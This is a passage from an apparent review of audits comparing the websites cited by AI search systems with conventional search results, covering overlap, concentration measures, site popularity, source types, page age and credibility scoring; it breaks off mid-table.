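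Xu and colleagues reported the highest agreement. They found 48.0% of an Overview's domains among the first ten links they had stored and 70.2% somewhere on the first page. The remaining 29.8%, which were absent from the page, were if anything slightly more credible than the others. Kirsten and colleagues had found almost the same share in Google's top ten half a year earlier, 47%, despite very different queries.

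Links further down a results page add fewer matches. The first five links matched 31.5% of an Overview's domains, or about six percentage points per link. The next five added about three points each, and the remaining links about one point each. Part of the decline occurs because later links often repeat a site that has already appeared. The decline also suggests that Overviews favour the sites Google ranks highest, though they omit many of them.

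Matches on large platforms such as YouTube, which are weak evidence of shared content, might have inflated the 70.2%. In the published counts, 71.5% of about 61,000 citations went to a domain on the same results page. The share is 67.9% without YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, so those platforms raised the figure only slightly.

The 44.4% in the health audit and the 31.5% for trending queries both concern the top five, but they aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of the search results and the second is a share of the Overview's sources. As a share of the Overview's sources, the health audit's figure is 27.1%. This is slightly lower than 31.5%, as one would expect when comparing pages instead of domains.

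### Could the difference be chance?

An AI system can return different sources when it receives the same query twice, so some mismatch with search would occur even if both used the same ranking. Comparing repeated runs of the same query shows how much mismatch to expect. Grossman and colleagues ran 100 of their queries twice at the same moment. For Overviews and search, both runs used the same simulated device and location. The table compares the results with the averages for different systems, which come from all 7,439 queries.

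| Lists compared | Jaccard similarity | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| Search, two runs | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AI Overviews, two runs | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Overviews and search | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and search | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Overviews and search results differ by much more than chance variation between runs would explain. Their Jaccard similarity is 0.18, compared with around 0.7 for two runs of either one. Two Overviews for the same query share about seven of their nine sources, while an Overview and the search results beside it share fewer than three. Gemini's sources vary more, with only about six in ten shared between two runs, but its runs still overlap far more with each other than with search results.

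The searcher's device and location don't explain the difference between an Overview and its search results either, because both come from a single request and so share the same device and location. Changing the simulated city from Newark to Austin lowered the similarity between two Overviews only from 0.66 to 0.64, while changing from a phone to a desktop computer lowered it to 0.55.

Over longer periods the sources change much more. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found an average link overlap of 18% between the two sets of Overviews, compared with 45% for organic search. Some of the two-month difference is random variation, but most of it is probably real change, such as new web pages and updates to Google's systems, because simultaneous runs are so similar. The average number of links in an Overview also fell, from 8.4 to 7.2.

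In the other audit, the overlap between Overviews and the search results shown beside them was coincidentally also 18%. The queries were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an Overview can differ from its own earlier version about as much as it differs from search. An auditor who collected AI answers in July and search results in September would record a lot of disagreement caused only by the delay.

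The two audits differ on how consistent Gemini is. Kirsten and colleagues found that Gemini and organic search were the two most consistent systems over two months. Grossman and colleagues found Gemini the least consistent of three systems when they ran it twice at the same time. The difference may be due to temperature, a setting that controls randomness, which the first team set to zero and the second left at Gemini's default. If so, Gemini's measured consistency depends partly on the temperature the auditor chooses.

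Random variation limits what anyone can conclude about a single page, although it doesn't explain the low averages. If two Overviews generated at the same time share seven sources out of nine, a hospital's guide to fasting that is missing from one answer could well appear in the next. A researcher needs many queries or many runs to claim that a system avoids a particular site.

### Could it be the sub-queries?

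An AI system that writes its own searches may be choosing pages that rank high for those searches, while the auditor compares its choices with the results for a query the system never used. This does happen in some systems. Kirsten and colleagues report that Gemini searched the web for more than 99.5% of their queries and rephrased the query at least once each time it searched.

Even trivial changes in wording can alter Google's conventional search results. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "what is" with "what's", shortening "United States" to "U.S." or removing a question mark. The RBO between results for the original and edited queries was 0.74, compared with 0.86 for two runs of an identical query. A sub-query about a narrower topic should alter the results far more than these edits did.

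The edits affected AI Overviews more, with RBO falling from 0.69 to 0.49. For Gemini, it fell only from 0.52 to 0.50. The researchers suggest that Overviews use a lighter model, which may rely more on exact keywords and less on what the user means. Alternatively, Gemini's rewriting may remove such small differences before the search, so that "what is" and "what's" lead to the same sub-queries. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

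Two of the overlap results also fit this explanation. Re-ranking Google's results for the original query could not produce the 27% of domains from outside the top hundred, but a different query easily could. And if Overviews and Gemini each write their own sub-queries, those queries would differ from each other as well as from the original, which would help explain why the two systems' sources resemble each other even less than they resemble search results.

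Sub-queries explain the differences between query types less well. A complex question should lead to more sub-queries than a simple one, and so to less overlap with search results. Gemini fit this pattern, with a similarity to search of 0.20 for ordinary users' searches, 0.14 for complex questions from Reddit and 0.11 for debate questions. Overviews showed the reverse, at 0.17, 0.21 and 0.24. Shopping phrases of a few words, which give a system little to break down, had the lowest overlap of all. Sub-queries may still matter for Overviews, but something else must be producing these differences, possibly the number of suitable pages on each subject.

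A direct test would run each of a system's sub-queries as an ordinary search and count how many of the cited pages appear in the results. Kirsten and colleagues could see Gemini's rewritten queries but did not match them to the citations. AI Overviews are harder to test this way because Google doesn't show the sub-queries on the results page.

The test would also need a control. Five sub-queries with ten results each supply up to fifty pages, and a longer list is likely to include more of the cited pages whichever searches produced it. The control would be the same number of related searches that the system did not write, such as other people's questions about fasting. If the system's own sub-queries returned many more of the pages it cited, that would be good evidence that they account for the low overlap. It still wouldn't explain why the system cited four of those fifty pages and not the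 others.

### Could it be publishers blocking AI?

Some of the highest-ranking pages are unavailable to AI systems because their owners have opted out. Website owners can block Google-Extended in robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what they may use. This forbids Google from training future Gemini models on the site and from using it as a source for Gemini's answers. Google says this does not affect the site's search ranking or AI Overviews.

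Grossman and colleagues discovered the effect of this setting by accident. They noticed that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including CNN, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, even though each appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews. Gemini also never cited Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yelp or Tripadvisor. All of these sites block Google-Extended. Their absence from Gemini's answers results from their owners' choice, so an audit would be wrong to treat it as a judgement on their quality.

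Blocking must lower Gemini's overlap with search, because a search result from a blocked site can never be a match. The effect on the average is probably small, though, since Overviews, which can use these sites, are only slightly more similar to search than Gemini is (0.18 against 0.16). On ordinary users' searches, Gemini scored higher than Overviews despite the blocks. Recalculating the scores with the blocked sites removed from the search results would show how large the effect is, but Grossman and colleagues do not report this.

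Sites that block Google-Extended were also significantly less likely to appear in Google's AI Overviews than in search, although the setting should make no difference. The analysis compared sites that at least one of the systems had returned for the same query, and it accounted for each site's popularity and type of content. The *New York Times*, Yelp, IMDb and Facebook were among the sites that appeared less often in the Overviews.

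The researchers found a correlation but did not establish a cause. Sites that block AI crawlers may also differ in other ways. For example, more of them may have paywalls or pages that are hard to extract a passage from. Comparing the same sites before and after they introduced the block would provide much stronger evidence. A causal effect would be worrying, because it would mean that blocking one Google product reduced a site's visibility in another despite Google's assurance.

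Owners' choices could affect Overviews more directly through other settings, but which settings were available depends on the date of the audit. When Xu and colleagues collected their data in spring 2026, an owner could keep a page out of Overviews only with general search controls. The "noindex" tag removes a page from search as well, so it creates no mismatch. The "nosnippet" tag creates a mismatch because the page stays in search results, but it also removes the text extract that persuades people to click, so owners have a strong reason not to use it.

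The health audit began about two weeks after Google reportedly extended its separate opt-out for AI answers to websites worldwide. Some of the 8,031 pages that appeared only in the search results may therefore belong to publishers who had just opted out of AI answers. This could not have affected the earlier audits. Agnoli and colleagues did not check for the setting, so the number of such pages could be negligible or substantial.

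None of these controls can add a page to an AI answer. If a publisher withdraws its fasting guide, the natural replacement is the next page down in Google's results. Blocking can therefore explain why an Overview leaves out the second-ranked page, but not why more than 40% of its links come from outside the top 100 results.

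## Measuring how concentrated the sources are

AI answers and search results pages can have very few sources in common even if neither draws on a wider range of websites than the other. Each may, for example, repeatedly use the same twenty websites, with a different twenty for each. Whether AI systems narrow or widen the part of the web that people see depends on how they distribute their citations across many answers.

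### Concentration, popularity and variety

People who call AI sources "narrow" may mean any of three things. Concentration is the share of all citations that goes to a few websites. Popularity is how well known the cited websites are, which researchers usually judge by web traffic rankings. Variety is the number of different websites cited in a single answer.

These properties can vary independently. Suppose an assistant answers a thousand health questions and cites the Mayo Clinic, Wikipedia, WebMD and Britain's National Health Service each time. Every answer has four well-known sources, but the citations across all the answers are extremely concentrated. If the assistant cited the same four obscure supplement shops every time, the concentration would be identical, but the sources would be far less popular. If it instead based each answer on a different little-known blog, no site would receive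 more than a thousandth of the citations, but each answer would rely on a single website.

### The concentration measures

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the percentage of all citations that go to the k most cited sites. A top-5 share of 40% means the five most cited sites receive 40% of all citations. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the other 60% is distributed.

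The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes every site into account. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, gives the version that several audits use:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs of sites) ÷ (2 × n² × x̄)

Here n is the number of sites, xᵢ is the number of citations that site i receives, and x̄ is the average per site. The sum includes each pair of sites twice, once in each order. The result is 0 when all sites have the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site out of many gets nearly all the citations.

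The Herfindahl index, best known as a measure of how far a few companies dominate a market, is calculated here by squaring each site's share of citations and adding the results. It equals the chance that two citations picked at random lead to the same site (allowing the same citation to come up twice). Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally cited sites that would produce the same value, which is often easier to picture.

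Suppose an assistant cites five sites 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. The top site has 5 of the 10 citations, so the top-1 share is 50%. To calculate the Gini coefficient, we add the differences between each pair of sites. The site with 5 citations differs from the others by 3, 4, 4 and 4, and the site with 2 differs from the last three by 1 each. These differences add up to 18, or 36 with every pair counted twice, so the Gini coefficient is 36 ÷ (2 × 25 × 2) = 0.36. The Herfindahl index is 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.32, equivalent to about 3.1 equally cited sites. The table compares this example with two other ways of distributing ten citations.

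| Citations per site | Top-1 share | Gini | Herfindahl | Equivalent number of equally cited sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ten sites, once each | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally an assistant's citations are spread across the sites it cites. An assistant that cites only two websites, equally often, therefore has a Gini of zero, the same as one that never cites any site twice. A Gini is safer to read together with the number of sites cited or a top-k share.

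Gini values from audits of different sizes are not directly comparable. Suppose an assistant answers one question with eight sources from eight sites, which gives a Gini of 0. It answers a second question with eight more sources, one from a site it has already cited and seven from seven new sites. The Gini is now 0.06, although the way the assistant chooses sources has not changed. As an audit adds questions, sites like Wikipedia collect hundreds of citations while each answer brings in more sites that are cited only once, so the Gini usually keeps rising.

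The calculation also leaves out sites with no citations. If it included the millions of sites an assistant could have cited, all the values would be close to 1. A fairer comparison would calculate the coefficient on random samples of the same number of citations from each system. The Herfindahl index and the top-5 share depend mostly on the most-cited sites, so sample size affects them much less once an audit has collected thousands of citations.

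### AI Overviews and Google's results page

Xu and colleagues provide the only direct comparison of concentration between AI answers and the results page around them. Their figures for spring 2026 go against the idea that AI concentrates attention on fewer sites:

| Most frequent sites | Share of AI Overview citations | Share of first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 20.0% | 47.0% |
| Top 10 | 29.7% | 54.5% |
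| Top 50 | 48.3% | 67.6% |
| Top 100 | 57.1% | 72.3% |

The published shares also give a minimum value for the Herfindahl index. The first-page links were at least as concentrated as if they had been split equally among 22 sites. For the Overviews, the figure is about 88 sites.

In both lists, more than half of the sites appeared only once in forty days (56.2% in the Overviews and 52.5% on the results pages). The results pages contained about twice as many different sites (15,383 against 7,466) because they had four times as many links. Results pages can therefore be more concentrated than Overviews and still link to more different sites.

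The first-page links were not all organic results, however, and probably include those in video and social media boxes. Eleven platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Instagram account for 49.9% of the first-page links and 14.2% of the Overview citations. Without them, the rest of the top hundred sites take about 45% of the remaining first-page links and about 50% of the remaining Overview citations, so the order reverses. (This assumes that all eleven platforms are among the top hundred on both sides. The smaller ones may not be, but in the Overviews they hardly affect the total.)

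Most of the gap therefore seems to come from a handful of platforms, and whether to include them depends on the purpose of the comparison. Video boxes count when comparing what users see on the page, but they are a poor guide to whether Overviews are more or less concentrated than Google's ranking of web pages. In that second comparison, the two look broadly similar, with Overviews perhaps slightly more concentrated.

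The choice of queries also affects these figures. About half of the searches used queries that trended on more than one date, and repeating a query tends to bring up the same sites. Sport supplied a third of the Overview citations, which probably helped *USA Today* become the fifth most cited site, after YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook and Instagram. The repeats affect both lists, but a set of varied health questions probably wouldn't produce the same top five.

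Grossman and colleagues compared AI sources with a cleaner list, containing only organic search results, and found that organic search used fewer different domains overall than the AI systems did. The organic lists were also a little shorter, which would account for part of the difference. The researchers did not calculate a concentration measure, so their data don't show how evenly the AI systems' citations were spread across domains.

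### Baidu's overviews

The audit by Li and colleagues in the summer of 2026 found much higher concentration on Baidu than on Google:

| Setting | Overviews | References | Different sites | Gini | Top-1 share as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Chinese | 410 | 6,154 | 443 | 0.895 | 27.1% |
| Google, Chinese | 487 | 9,053 | 2,843 | 0.500 | 6.6% |
| Google, English | 484 | 8,061 | 2,677 | 0.462 | 5.5% |

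The top-1 shares are inconsistent with the method Li and colleagues describe, which counts each site at most once per overview. Under that method, no site could have more than 6.7% of Baidu's references (410 overviews, 6,154 references) or 5.4% of Google's in Chinese. Both top-1 shares are higher, with Google's at 6.6%. The most likely explanation is that the counts include repeated references to the same site within an overview. That would also help explain why Google's overviews seemed to cite so many more websites in this audit than in others.

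Baidu's sources are more concentrated than Google's even without considering the top-1 shares. Baidu used 443 sites for 410 overviews, most often its own services, while Google used more than six times as many sites for a similar number of overviews. A typical Baidu answer has about fifteen references, but the next answer is likely to draw on the same small group of sites.

Li and colleagues did not collect either company's organic results. Baidu's ordinary search may rely on Baidu's own services just as heavily, in which case the AI overviews only reproduce that concentration. The audit is good evidence that the sources in AI overviews can be highly concentrated, but it can't show that adding AI to Baidu's search narrowed the range of sources.

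### Chat assistants

Allaham and Diakopoulos report a Gini coefficient of 0.68 for the combined citations of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which indicates an unequal distribution. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, including about 3.6% for Wikipedia, so most citations went to other sites. Of all the domains cited, 59.1% received a single citation and 16.5% received two.

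The separate values were 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot, all lower than the combined 0.68. The combined value is higher because each assistant's figure leaves out the sites that only the others cited. If all five calculations used the same list of websites, adding the counts together couldn't produce more inequality than the most unequal assistant has on its own. Although ChatGPT's value is below the combined one, ChatGPT spreads its citations less evenly than the average assistant.

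Perplexity had a lower Gini coefficient than ChatGPT but cited fewer different domains, 1,750 against 3,964. ChatGPT gave nearly twice as many sources per answer, 14.7 against 7.9, which increased its number of domains and most likely its Gini coefficient.

Two other audits used the same coefficient on different questions. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) covered four consumer markets, including telecommunications and sporting goods, from January to March 2026. *Ask Again* (2026) put each question to each system many times.

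| Audit | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| *Ask Again* | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

ChatGPT's Gini coefficient ranges from 0.65 to 0.81 across the three audits, a wider spread than the gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity in two of them. A single Gini for ChatGPT therefore means little without details of the audit's design. Perplexity has the lowest value of the three assistants in every audit, while the order of ChatGPT and Gemini varies. Because the audits used such different questions and methods, Perplexity's consistent rank deserves more confidence than any of the individual values.

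Repeating a question can raise the Gini coefficient for reasons that have little to do with an assistant favouring a few sites overall. If it cites the same seven sites on every run, a hundred runs multiply every count by a hundred and leave the coefficient unchanged. If it cites one regular source and several new ones each time, the regular source's count reaches a hundred while the others stay near one, so the coefficient rises. In *Ask Again*, the domains cited in two ChatGPT answers to the same question had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for Perplexity. This instability may account for some of ChatGPT's high Gini coefficient in that paper.

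*Don't Measure Once* also includes Google's AI Mode, which had the highest average Gini coefficient, at 0.78. The paper's values average 0.72 across all systems and markets, and it concludes from them that a small number of domains receive the vast majority of citations. A Gini coefficient of that size isn't enough to show this, since Allaham and Diakopoulos found one almost as high even though the top 25 domains received less than a quarter of the citations.

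### Concentration in the news

Concentration can also be stronger in one part of the web than in the rest. Yang studied 366,087 citations in Search Arena, the collection where Allaham and Diakopoulos got their political and health questions. The citations came from answers that 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users between March and May 2025. They linked to 83,533 different domains.

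Yang measured concentration only for the 32,865 citations to news outlets, 9% of the total. In every company's models, a small number of outlets received a disproportionate share of these citations. The totals also suggest concentration, since the average news outlet had about 18 citations and the average site of any other kind had about four. The large total number of citations shouldn't be read as evidence about how concentrated the other 91% are.

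The most-cited news outlet was Reuters for OpenAI's models, indiatimes.com for Google's and the BBC for Perplexity's. Yang compared the models' news citations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models cite outlets in the same proportions. Scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.99 between models from the same company and from 0.11 to 0.58 between models from different companies. The combined figures therefore overstate the range of news that a person using only one assistant gets.

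Yang points to earlier audits of search engines and news aggregators that also found a few popular outlets taking most of the places, so AI can't be blamed for all of this concentration. Without search results for the same questions, there is no way to know whether the assistants made news sources more or less concentrated.

### How popular the cited sites are

The evidence on popularity is better, because two audits compared AI sources with organic results using the same yardstick. Both used Tranco, a list that ranks websites by popularity for academic research. Grossman and colleagues calculated how often each system's sources came from the 1,000 most popular domains:

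| Sources counted | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Top source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Across whole lists, Overviews and organic search include very popular sites at almost the same rate. But Google's first organic result comes from a very popular site more than half the time, compared with only 40% for the first source in an Overview. Google Search evidently puts the more popular sites first. Overviews do this much less, although the order of their links may reflect the order of the text more than any judgement about which source is best. Either way, the order affects which sources readers see, because an Overview shows only three by default.

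Gemini cites popular sites less often throughout, partly because many large publishers and platforms block it. But even after Grossman and colleagues accounted for blocking and the type of site, both Gemini and Overviews were significantly less likely than search to cite popular domains. The difference was largest for domains ranked between 1,000 and 10,000, which have many visitors but are often not widely known.

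Gemini also cited the largest number of distinct domains from outside the top 10,000, while organic search had the most from inside it. Overviews cited more domains than search only beyond rank 100,000. Grossman and colleagues suggest that conventional search gives more weight to popularity and reputability, but Tranco measures only popularity. A university clinic's site can rank far below Facebook and still be a much better source on fasting.

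Kirsten and colleagues found a similar but smaller difference across more systems. In their audit, the million most popular sites supplied 89% of organic results, compared with 81% to 86% of the sources used by the five AI systems. The top 1,000 sites supplied 38% of organic results and 34% of the sources in Overviews. That organic share is almost identical to the 37.8% above, even though the queries differed and the measurements were several months apart, which suggests that the share is fairly stable.

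Perplexity Sonar's median site ranked 5,647th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for Google's organic search. But GPT-4o with an optional search tool had a median of 1,124th, so its typical source was more popular than Google's. This held for every set of queries except shopping.

That result is weaker than it looks. The medians cover only sites in Tranco's top million, and 19% of this system's sources fell outside it, against 11% for organic search, so the calculation left out more of its obscure sources. A slightly smaller share of its sources came from the top 1,000 sites, 35% against 38% for organic search. And because the system averaged only a quarter of a link per query, the finding is based on roughly 1,200 links, compared with about 47,000 organic results. Kirsten and colleagues also report that the popularity of the sites the two GPT-4o systems retrieved shifted by up to 40,000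 ranks between their summer and September runs.

### Does AI narrow the web or widen it?

The evidence suggests that Google's AI Overviews modestly widen, rather than narrow, the range of sites used as sources. They cite more sites than organic search does and list famous ones first less often. However, they use popular sites nearly as much as search does overall, and their much lower concentration depends on video and social platforms. The evidence of widening is stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though partly because publishers block it.

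Perplexity's popularity figures suggest that it draws on a wider range of sources than conventional search, but no audit has directly compared the concentration of sources in Perplexity, ChatGPT or Copilot with that in search. GPT-4o with optional search is the only system whose typical source was more popular than Google's, but it cited too little to narrow or widen the range of sources much. Baidu's overviews draw on a very narrow range, though it may be no narrower than that of Baidu's own search.

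Researchers could test this for chat assistants without much difficulty. They could run the 712 questions from Allaham and Diakopoulos through a search engine, take as many organic links as each assistant had citations, and compare the share going to the top 25 sites. They would need a separate comparison for each assistant, because a combined figure would again hide the differences between them.

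Even that test would give every question the same weight. If a million people ask whether intermittent fasting is safe and ten ask about phosphorylated proteins, the four sites cited for fasting get nearly all the exposure, even if the whole audit lists many sites. To measure how concentrated people's actual exposure is, researchers would need to know how often people ask each question, and the companies that run these systems hold that information.

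## Comparing the kind and quality of sources

Popularity and concentration don't show whether AI systems choose good pages, so some researchers sort the cited websites by type, such as government sites, news outlets and social media, while others score them for credibility. Types are easier to agree on, but sorting by type puts careful and careless health ministries in the same government category.

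### Types of source

Grossman and colleagues classified websites using categories from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. In the same analysis that covered blocking and popularity, they estimated how a site's type affected its chance of appearing in each AI system compared with search. Both AI systems were significantly less likely than search to cite government and educational institutions, and no more likely to cite sites with known security threats.

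For questions about individual politicians, both AI systems cited congress.gov less often than search did. Overviews relied more on professional journalism from the *New York Times*, Politico and AP News, while Gemini relied more on Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI.

Both systems also cited popular sites less often than search did, but *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found the opposite for Overviews. The study ran the same set of roughly 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025. Overviews linked to the 1,000 most visited websites more often than search did, and to less visited sites less often. The study's data come from many more countries, and it ranked sites with a list from Cisco instead of Tranco, but it isn't clear that either difference could reverse the result.

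Overviews cited google.com and youtube.com for a larger share of queries than organic search did. Gemini also favoured YouTube, by a smaller margin. Grossman and colleagues compared the AI answers only with organic results, but a results page often also has separate video boxes full of YouTube links. A comparison with the whole page might give a different result, so these findings are not enough to conclude that Google promotes its own properties.

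Xu and colleagues defined user-generated content as material from eleven platforms that lack strong editorial moderation, including YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. These platforms accounted for 14.2% of the citations in Google's AI Overviews and 49.9% of first-page links. Their share was lower in the Overviews for all 19 topics, with the narrowest gap in health (10.7% against 26.7%) and the widest in science (15.3% against 56.2%). Overviews may therefore cite more YouTube than the organic results do, but much less user-generated content than the page as a whole. To test whether Google favours YouTube because it owns it, a researcher could check whether other companies' assistants cite YouTube as often for the same questions.

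Reddit, which people often associate with AI answers, accounted for less than 1% of the Overview citations. Only 3.4% of the sources that did not appear on the results page were user-generated, compared with 18.5% of those that did. The extra searches behind an Overview therefore don't seem to bring in many social media posts. However, the definition of user-generated content is crude, because it includes a cardiologist's lecture on YouTube but excludes an anonymous blog on its own domain.

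Hagar and Diakopoulos (2026), cited by Agnoli and colleagues, found more user-generated content in Overviews than in conventional results. Leaving video and social media boxes out of the conventional results could also produce that difference.

In a study of shopping, Chen and colleagues sent 300 queries about consumer electronics to Google and four AI systems and sorted the sources into three types. Brand sites belong to companies, "earned" media are independent news and review outlets, and social sites carry users' posts. Figures marked "about" are the remainder after subtracting the published shares from 100%.

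| System | Independent media | Brand sites | Social sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 41% | 26% | 34% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | about 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | about 35% | 8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 50% | 39% | about 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 46% | about 8% |

All four AI systems cited far fewer social sites than Google returned, and their choices depended more on what the user wanted than Google's did. For comparisons such as "Best budget noise-canceling headphones under $200", independent media supplied 59% to 86% of their sources, while social sites were the largest group on Google, at 41%. For purchases, brand sites supplied 52% to 68% of the AI systems' sources. Both patterns seem reasonable, since people need tests to choose headphones and a shop to buy them. But citing fewer social sites gives users fewer owners' accounts of how a product held up after a year,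 because those accounts are mostly on social sites.

GPT-4o assigned most of the labels, including those for its own citations, although a manual spot-check found high agreement. "Independent" means only that the manufacturer doesn't own the outlet, and many review sites earn commission on the products they recommend.

Agnoli and colleagues found that, on health topics, commercial publishers made up a larger share of Overview citations than of top search results. The Cleveland Clinic, the Mayo Clinic and Britain's National Health Service together supplied 16.9% of the top five search results but 10.2% of Overview citations. WebMD, Healthline and Ubie, a symptom-checking company, supplied 3.5% of the search results and 5.1% of the citations. The US National Institutes of Health had about the same share of both.

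Those percentages overstate the shift, because the Overviews cited many more pages in total. The Cleveland Clinic appeared almost as often in the Overviews as in the top five (1,119 pages against 1,158), and the Mayo Clinic appeared more often (929 against 839). The Overviews mostly added other sources rather than replacing these two clinics, but they included fewer pages from the National Health Service (364 against 442).

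### The age of the pages

Chen and colleagues also compared the age of the pages for 100 ranking queries on electronics and 100 on cars. Their software searched each page's code and text for a date, preferring the publication date to the date of the last update.

| System | Electronics: median age | Electronics: pages with a date | Cars: median age | Cars: pages with a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
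| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 days | 93% | 148 days | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 80 days | 93% | 162 days | 73% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 days | 63% | 217 days | 43% |
| Google Search | 130 days | 62% | 493 days | 44% |

The AI systems' pages were newer, but the medians leave out pages without a date. Claude and GPT-4o's advantage could be larger than the table shows if undated pages tend to be old, or smaller if those pages tend to be new. Perplexity gives the fairest comparison with Google because the software could date nearly the same share of pages from each. Perplexity's dated pages were still about 30% newer than Google's for electronics and more than 50% newer for cars.

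The researchers also calculated a freshness score that accounts for the missing dates. They averaged 1 ÷ (1 + age in days) over the dated pages and multiplied the result by the share of pages with a date, which treats undated pages as infinitely old. A page from today adds 1 to the sum and a page from a hundred days ago adds about 0.01, so a few very new pages can decide the result. GPT-4o narrowly had the highest score for electronics, even though Claude's typical page was newer.

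A page's age is not a general measure of its quality. New pages are useful to someone buying a laptop, but a long-term trial from five years ago may be better evidence on the safety of intermittent fasting than an article from last week.

### How researchers score credibility

Xu and colleagues used PC1, a score that Lin and colleagues published in 2023. They calculated it by applying principal component analysis to several sets of ratings of news websites, some by experts and some by members of the public. PC1 is the weighted sum of these ratings that keeps as much of their variation as possible. It gives each of 11,520 domains a number from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Some parts of a site have their own entry, such as facebook.com/news at 0.833.

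According to *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), the organisation Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) labels the factual reporting of around 8,000 news and media domains on a scale from "very high" to "very low", with a separate label for satire. These labels are easy to understand, but two outlets with the same label can differ considerably.

Both measures rate a whole outlet, so a newspaper's best investigation and worst opinion column get the same score. Health researchers have older checklists that apply to individual pages. The JAMA criteria, from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, cover whether a page names a qualified author, gives its references, discloses funding and conflicts of interest, and shows a date. Agnoli and colleagues kept two criteria from HONcode, which comes from a scheme that certified health websites. One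 covers the authority of the author or publisher, and the other covers whether the page presents itself as a supplement to a doctor's care.

These checklists measure accountability rather than accuracy. A supplement shop's page can name a doctor, list twenty studies, show a date and link to a disclosure policy, and still overstate the benefits of fasting. A charity's leaflet would fail on attribution if it had no reference list, even if it were accurate.

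### Websites without a score

Audits of source credibility normally leave out sites that have no rating. Suppose an answer about fasting cites a newspaper, a hospital, a supplement shop and a personal blog, but only the newspaper is rated. The answer's average credibility is then the newspaper's score, even if the shop is unreliable. This makes comparisons between AI assistants and search engines misleading when the unrated sites they cite differ.

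PC1 quality ratings cover 60.4% of the AI Overview references that Xu and colleagues collected and 48.6% of the first-page search links. Most of the unrated sources are social platforms or sites owned by brands or organisations, such as nfl.com. The rated sources averaged 0.732 in AI Overviews and 0.611 on the first page.

By a rough calculation, the Overviews would stay ahead if unrated sites had the same average score in both the Overviews and the search results, whatever that score was. If the unrated AI sources averaged 0.5, the unrated search links would have to average about 0.67 to cancel the lead, which seems unlikely for a group with so many social media links. But unrated sites could easily erase or reverse a gap of a hundredth of a point, as in some of the comparisons below.

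Researchers can also use rules to classify sources that have no rating. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* counted government sites and research publications as credible and social media as mixed, and excluded whatever still had no rating. This brings in many more sources, but it requires assuming that every government site is reliable.

One very common site can also strongly affect average credibility ratings. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) converted MBFC's ratings to a scale from −10 to 10 and compared six AI systems with Google and Bing. Wikipedia, rated −0.9, accounted for 32% of the domain appearances they scored. It made up 41% of Gemini's, and Gemini had the lowest average credibility of all. Rating Wikipedia differently would change that result more than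 any change in how Gemini chooses among news outlets.

### Conflicting results on quality

The audits disagree on whether AI systems cite better or worse sources than search does:

| Audit | Measure | Search results used | Result for AI sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | PC1 | Whole first page | More credible: 0.732 against 0.611 |
| Aral and colleagues | MBFC | Google results | Fewer high-credibility and more low-credibility sources |
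| Agnoli and colleagues | JAMA and HONcode | Top 5 without videos | Lower on four of six criteria, no difference on two |
| Grossman and colleagues, politicians only | MBFC | First-page organic results | Slightly more questionable sources |
| Zhang and colleagues | MBFC | First pages of Google and Bing | Mostly between Google and Bing |

Xu and colleagues found that Overviews scored higher in all 19 topic categories, and the difference was statistically significant in 16. In health, Overviews averaged 0.737, compared with 0.645.

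Aral and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in the opposite direction. Their queries came mainly from collections of real questions on all sorts of subjects, and many of the best sources for these are not news outlets. MBFC concentrates on news, so their comparison probably covers only a minority of the links.

For the health questions, the table gives the average share of pages that met each criterion. The effect size is the average difference between the two lists divided by the standard deviation of the differences across questions. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is considered small.

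| Criterion | What a page needs in order to pass | AI Overviews | Top 5 results | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship (JAMA) | A named person with credentials, or a trusted health domain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Attribution (JAMA) | A reference section, a numbered citation link or two external links | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.06 |
| Disclosure (JAMA) | A disclosure statement or a link to a named policy | 0.32 | 0.35 | −0.12 |
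| Currency (JAMA) | A visible date | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
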